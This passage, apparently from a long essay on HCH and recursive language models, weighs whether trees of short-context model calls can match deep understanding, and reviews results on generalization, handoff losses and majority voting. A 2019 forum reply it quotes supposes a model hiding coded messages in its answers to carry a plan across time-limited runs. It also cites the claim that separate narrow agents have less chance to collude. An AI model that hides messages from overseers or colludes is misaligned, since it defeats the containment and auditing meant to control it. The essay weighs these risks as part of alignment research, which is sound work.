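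Pointers might help with that. A person could pass on a theorem labeled with its purpose, and the next person could use it without reading its contents. But to get to general relativity, somebody has to notice that gravity might be a matter of geometry. It is hard to see who would notice this if nobody knew both subjects well enough to compare them.

cousin_it asked Christiano to explain his guess by describing typical days for people at different levels of the tree. This would have been the right kind of evidence, since even a rough sketch would have shown where the first new concept was supposed to come from. The thread ends with that request.

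### One person thinking for a long time

Part of the disagreement is about what HCH should be equivalent to. Christiano introduced it as a way to specify a person's enlightened judgment, and some alignment researchers say it has the same benefits as one person thinking for a very long time. Others see no reason to expect anything like that from a tree of people who each think briefly.

Defenders of the comparison use the example of someone deciding where to buy a house. Say there are 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and the buyer cares about 20 features, such as safety, price and how pleasant it is to walk around. That makes 120,000 judgements. At 15 minutes each, they would take one person 15 years of full-time work. A tree could give each judgement to a different copy of the buyer, have other copies combine them into a verdict on each of the 6,000 neighbourhoods, and then compare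 the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

The example works because somebody has already divided the decision into features. A person who spent 15 years on it might discover that they cared about something missing from the list, such as how a place feels in winter. The root would have written its list of features in its first few minutes. It could ask other copies what the list left out, but each of them would be just as new to the subject.

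Nobody knows what a person would be like after thinking for 10,000 years, or whether their judgement would still be worth trusting. Yudkowsky raises a related worry with an imaginary Go program whose moves improve somewhat if it runs for longer. If its play stops improving at some point, running it longer won't make it a champion. He argues that amplification works only if the thing being amplified could become very smart given unlimited time, and Christiano is betting that humans could.

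Some defenders have retreated to the more modest claim that a tree of non-experts only has to do what an expert can do, not resemble one person thinking for a long time. That seems to me enough for most purposes. For example, a very large number of copies of a business owner might draft a contract as well as a lawyer. This claim avoids the doubtful equivalence, but the main difficulty remains because a lawyer's skill also takes years to acquire.

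### Nodes that already know calculus

Results on RLMs provide very little evidence about any of this, because every node has had the equivalent of a long education. GPT-5.2 learned calculus, Hessian-free optimization and general relativity in training, and its subcalls have that knowledge too. Yudkowsky's people have to fit everything they learn into one day.

LongCoT-mini is an especially poor test of understanding because a model can already solve the parts of its problems. The hints even describe the subcalls to the root as "genius-level" reasoners that it should trust with any single part. Zhang and Khattab's general idea, which they call the mismanaged geniuses hypothesis, is that language models are more capable than they seem and that people use them badly. If it is right, a better division of work will get more out of models that already understand a subject, but Yudkowsky's question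 is about nodes that don't understand it.

Questions about large codebases come slightly closer, because a particular codebase may be new to a model. But each question in CodeQA depends on a fixed number of files, so a node needs to understand only a small part of the codebase, and it can already program.

### An experiment on understanding

A proper test would need nodes that lack an idea, and a limit that prevents any one of them from acquiring it. Researchers could invent a mathematical subject with its own objects and rules, and write a long textbook for it in which later chapters depend on earlier ones. The experiment could then run as follows:

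1. Give a model the whole textbook and as much room to reason as it likes, and find out how many tokens it needs before it can pass an exam. Suppose the answer is 300,000.
2. Limit each node to 30,000 tokens for reading, reasoning and writing together, with nothing erased. Confirm that a single node with this limit fails the exam.
3. Build a tree of such nodes with a generous total budget, say 30 million tokens. Let them pass short messages and pointers to the textbook, and use code only to store and look up text.
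4. Spend the same 30 million tokens on separate nodes that each attempt the exam alone, and take the most common answers. This shows how much the tree gains from repeated guessing.
5. Include exam questions that need a new definition, one that doesn't appear in the textbook but makes a difficult problem easy.
6. Show the tree several proposed solutions, some with a flaw that only someone who understood the main idea would notice, and ask which ones it would accept.

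The fifth step corresponds to inventing Hessian-free optimization, and the sixth to Yudkowsky's concern that nobody in the tree could tell good uses of an idea from bad ones. If the tree came close to the unrestricted model on both, while separate nodes kept failing, that would be the first good evidence for the understanding claim. A tree that passed the ordinary questions but accepted the flawed solutions would behave much as Yudkowsky predicted. If the tree did no better than the separate nodes, defenders of HCH could still argue that the model was bad at dividing questions, so the test would be worth repeating with advice like the hints for LongCoT-mini.

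The researchers could also vary the limit. If 100,000 tokens per node were enough but 30,000 were not, however large the tree, there would be a minimum number of tokens per node below which adding nodes stops helping. The commenter who trusted scientists given a week but not those given ten minutes expected such a threshold.

The hardest part would be making sure the nodes lack the idea. Removing calculus from a model's training data would be expensive and probably incomplete, since physics, economics and engineering texts are full of rates of change. Using an invented subject avoids that problem, but mathematicians tend to build new subjects out of old ones, so a model might recognise a familiar theory under its new names, much as Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the questions in OOLONG.

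## Bigger nodes or more nodes

In 2019, a contributor to an online forum on AI alignment asked why anyone would split up a question if one node could think for longer. Suppose a model gives the answer that an average person would reach after ten minutes of thought. The user can raise the ten minutes to 1,000 days, and the computation required rises in proportion. The same amount of computation can then produce either one answer after 1,000 days of thought or 144,000 answers after ten minutes each. The contributor also asked whether the single long run would be any more dangerous than the many short ones.

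One reply was that a short limit mostly saves money on training examples. For safety, it matters more that the model tries only to answer the question it received. A model that hid coded messages in its answers could carry a plan from one ten-minute run to the next, so the time limit alone would not contain the model.

The person who replied also doubted that a model trained on ten-minute sessions would still behave like a person when it ran for 1,000 days. Someone on day 500 of a problem may be in states of mind that never occur in the first ten minutes, so the training examples would not include them. Arithmetic is an exception, because long multiplication repeats the steps of short multiplication. The contributor answered that a model might simulate something like a brain, one moment at a time, and would then need no new skill to keep going. The two agreed that it is an open question how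 long a person has to think before more time adds nothing new in kind.

The same choice between bigger nodes and more nodes arises in real products as context windows grow. Claude Fable 5.2's window of a million tokens is nearly four times GPT-5's input limit. The most direct argument for using more nodes is that models still lose accuracy on long inputs that fit in the window. If they used every token of such a large window well, most texts would need only one node.

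### Why short contexts carry over to longer problems

A node that sees only its own small question may also learn a better rule for answering it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models trained from scratch. Three of its four authors had also proved the theorems about local and global space.

The task was to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model learned from complete transcripts of such calculations, and the other from the same calculations cut into subcalls, each with its own context. Both had six layers and about 10 million parameters.

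Both models became almost perfect on new expressions of the kind they had trained on, though the recursive model needed fewer examples. They performed differently on calculations longer than the training limit of 595 tokens.

| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive model (%) | Transcript model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
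| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

Guessing a digit at random would also get about 10% accuracy. However, the design probably exaggerates the collapse, because both models learned a separate marker for each position in the text. A transcript model trained on 595-token transcripts learns little or nothing about the markers for positions far beyond that, so it might have failed on longer transcripts even if it had learned the right rule.

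Another set of experiments avoids most of this problem by planting a shortcut. In one, the expression squares a hidden value z twice and adds a number Y. During training, Yang and colleagues chose Y so that the final answer always equalled z. If z is 3, squaring it twice gives 9 and then 81, which becomes 1. Y is therefore 2, and the answer is 3. A model that reads the whole transcript can skip the addition and copy the 3 from an earlier line.

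In the test, Y no longer followed this pattern. With z = 3 and Y = 5, the right answer is 6. The transcript model was right 7.0% of the time and copied z 92.7% of the time. The recursive model scored 87.3%. Its root never receives z, and z can't be inferred from the 1 it does receive, because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all lead to 1 when squared twice. Across six such shortcuts, the transcript model scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive model between 86.0% and 99.7%.

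The theory assumes a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits its training data. If that rule takes L bits to describe and fits n random examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on similar examples is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a 10,000-bit rule, a million examples and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.7%. A transcript model can imitate the recursive one by ignoring everything outside the current subproblem, which makes its rule longer by at most a roughly constant factor. Doubling the rule's length raises the bound to only about 1.4%, so the recursive model has little advantage on familiar problems.

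On unfamiliar problems, it matters which rule the learner picked. Let Π(x) be the part of a transcript x that a node can see. A rule p that reads only this part has to treat equal parts equally:

if Π(x) = Π(x′), then p(x) = p(x′)

So if a node answers a subproblem correctly in training, it will also answer it correctly inside a larger problem of any length. Yang and colleagues also prove a converse for the transcript model. If the model finds a rule shorter than every rule that fits the data and reads only the visible part, the model must get some subproblem from its training wrong when that subproblem appears alone.

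This guarantee covers only contexts that appeared in training. In the longest calculations, some nodes had contexts of more than 115 tokens, the longest in training. Without those cases, the recursive model's accuracy on calculations more than five times the training limit rises from 76.4% to 85.0%. Splitting a problem therefore helps most when every piece resembles something the model already handles well. That is easy to arrange for arithmetic but much harder for a research question, where nobody knows in advance what the pieces will look like.

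### Training on two needles, testing on eight

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, as an RLM on texts with two needles, and it also improved on much longer texts with eight. In the test, MRCR, the model has to find a particular one of several similar passages hidden in a long text, such as the third poem on a given subject. Training took 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and a program scores the result.

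The longest test texts were about 16 times as long as the longest training texts, but the root could still read short excerpts and write a few lines of code, as it did in training.

Single models can carry skills over to longer texts too. *LoongRL* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 16,000-token texts. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tests, it scored 76.8 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 69.4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The difference was only 1.1 points at 16,000 tokens, so the advantage was largest far beyond the training length. But the model still lost more than 16 points between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens. Training on short texts can slow context rot in a single node, while an RLM can avoid much of it by keeping each node's input short.

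### Are short steps easier to check?

Many small steps may be easier to supervise than one long run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model with one narrow task needs to know little about the world and can affect little of it, and that overseers can more easily isolate it and audit its work. The paper adds that agents working separately on each step have less chance to collude.

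Ought (2020) tested a version of this idea with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, with subclaims and short quotes from the review, and a second expert added quotes against it. Other participants acted as judges. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without the full review, and estimated how likely the step's conclusion was to be true given the evidence in that step. An argument passed only if every step passed.

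The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. The full arguments averaged about four steps, and none had more than five. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the most favourable way of combining judgements, the full arguments led to the right verdict on 34 of the 49 claims, or 69%. Ten of the 24 true claims passed, and only one of the 25 false ones did. But Ought chose that method after seeing the data, and two other reasonable settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

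The judges often disagreed widely about the same step. On most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. When every step must pass, such disagreement can cause sound arguments to be rejected. If judges wrongly reject a sound step one time in five, an argument with five sound steps passes only 33% of the time.

Some mistakes came from the split itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotes, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review would have seen that one of them was a college graduate and that the reviewer was calling adults immature. This evidence was scattered over several paragraphs, so the second expert could not fit it into a short quote. In other arguments, the judges did not notice that necessary evidence was missing.

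A typical review of this kind takes a few minutes to read, so a slightly bigger node would have solved the first problem. Ought also expected larger trees and better instructions to help. The experiment shows that a short step can still be hard to judge, especially when its meaning depends on text that the judge can't see.

### What a handoff loses

Each time one node passes its work to another, something may go missing. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, tries to measure how much. Suppose a task turns up N findings, and a node that receives b of them keeps each one with probability C/b^δ. The exponent δ describes how much crowding hurts, and C is the chance of keeping a finding that arrives alone. With k levels of summary, the number of findings that reach the final answer is

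Cᵏ × N^(1 − δ)

Adding levels gives each node fewer findings, so each node keeps a larger share of them. But every finding then has to pass through more summaries, and the two effects cancel exactly, leaving a factor of C for each extra level.

From the records of 600 runs by research agents, He estimates δ at 0.34 and C at 0.571. Other records suggest that about one in sixteen instructions between agents leads to work that misses the point. With 100 findings, a single agent would keep about 12, two levels about 6, and three levels between 3 and 4.

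An RLM probably loses less than these estimates suggest. To estimate C, He counted a search result as kept if the agent's next message mentioned it, so a useless result that the agent ignored counted as a loss. An RLM's root also doesn't have to summarise answers that it keeps in variables. In He's model, splitting can help when nodes pass on nearly everything they receive.

He also finds a benefit in extra levels. A subcall's mistakes often disappear with its context, whereas a mistake in the root's context stays for the rest of the run. With 10,000 findings, a lone root has to read all of them, but a root with one level below it reads only 100 summaries. Weighing this benefit against the losses, He concludes that two or three levels are best for the systems studied. A single agent's cost also grows faster than its number of findings, and for the same money, two levels start to outperform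 one at about 400 findings.

A bigger node can also notice and repair its own mistakes. *MASIF* (2026) examined errors that arose partway through the work of multi-agent systems. Apart from trivial cases such as automatic retries, the most common ways of absorbing an error included the same agent correcting it (20.3% of all such errors) and the same agent working around it (14.3%). A fresh node that receives only a result is less likely to do either, because it can't see how the result came about. In Qwen3-Coder's RLM runs, extra levels had the opposite effect, giving syntax errors more places to occur.

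### A thousand steps in a row

As with 1,000 lines of a long text, a node that gets each step right 99.9% of the time gets through 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Now let three nodes attempt each step and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, and each fails with probability e = 0.001, the majority fails with probability

3e² − 2e³ ≈ 0.000003

and the whole task succeeds 99.7% of the time. At 99% per step, single attempts almost never complete the task, while majorities of three complete it 74% of the time.

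Voting works best when each node handles a small piece of the task. A node that is right 99% of the time on each step gets through 100 steps without an error in only 37% of attempts. If it handles all 1,000 steps of a task, it would need about 23,000 attempts on average to produce one without errors. A tree of small nodes can find and discard an error before later steps build on it.

Meyerson and colleagues used this in a system called MAKER, which they tested on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Single models had solved it reliably only up to five or six disks.

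Each node in MAKER makes one move. It receives the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The program keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single attempt is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the leading answer is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 99% and k = 3, the method would solve the full puzzle about 34% of the time. Raising k to 4 brings this to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is why the method can handle a million steps.

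GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, solved the whole puzzle this way with k = 3, without a wrong move. Its error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. This fits Yang and colleagues' account, because each node receives a position and a rule of a familiar kind, no matter how many moves came before.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) later cited MAKER as an example of its theory that splitting a task and cross-checking the parts can keep errors near zero. MAKER fits the theory only loosely, because the theory is about checks that logically determine whether a step is right, while MAKER only repeats a random attempt.

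The puzzle was also very easy to divide. Each node had the strategy in its instructions, and a program of a few lines could have solved it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between execution, which they tested, and insight, which they mostly left for future work. In early trials on multiplying large numbers, they also let models propose ways to split the task and vote on them, and they call the results promising.

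### Copies that make the same mistake

The 99.7% figure depends on errors being independent. Suppose instead that a model always gets 999 of the 1,000 steps right but misunderstands the remaining one and gets it wrong 90% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 99.9% per step, but a single attempt at each step completes the task only 10% of the time. Taking the majority answer from three attempts lowers the success rate to 2.8%, because the most common answer to the hard step is wrong and at least two attempts must be right.

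A mild form of this problem appeared in MAKER. One move took 18 rounds of voting, although nothing about it looked unusual. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves, but this happened on many more when the program accepted long or badly formatted replies. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded such replies, and they also suggest rewording the question between attempts. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with one in 1,000 for shorter ones.

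The problem is worse when a task calls for judgement. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, short programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated the correlation between errors, where 0 means independence and 1 means that two voters are always right or wrong together. For repeated attempts by the same model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. A majority vote of three such attempts was barely better than a single attempt.

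Models from different families did better but still had a correlation of about 0.6. In Li and Hai's simplest model, this puts a floor under the error of any majority, however large:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of one voter, ρ is the correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 80% and ρ = 0.6, even infinitely many voters would be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter. With ρ = 0.84, they would be wrong about 18% of the time.

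The two sets of results are compatible. A model that can move a disk correctly sometimes makes a mistake, which another attempt will usually fix, but a model that accepts a false claim will tend to accept it again. A bigger node made from the same model would accept the claim too, though it might find evidence against it if it read more.

### Why a count is more forgiving

Some tasks don't need every step to be right. Suppose 1,000 nodes each sort one question into one of two categories, with 500 questions in each, and every node has a 5% chance of a mistake. A chain of 1,000 steps that all had to be right would almost certainly fail at that error rate. Here, about 25 questions from each category end up in the other, and most of these mistakes cancel, so the final count for each category is typically off by about seven.

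The mistakes cancel only if they go both ways. If the model consistently puts one type of question in the wrong category, all 50 mistakes may point in the same direction, and the count comes out as 450 or 550. Asking three copies about each question would not help. A node that sees one question at a time can't notice the pattern, but a person who read a sample of the labels might, and so might a node large enough to see many labelled questions side by side.
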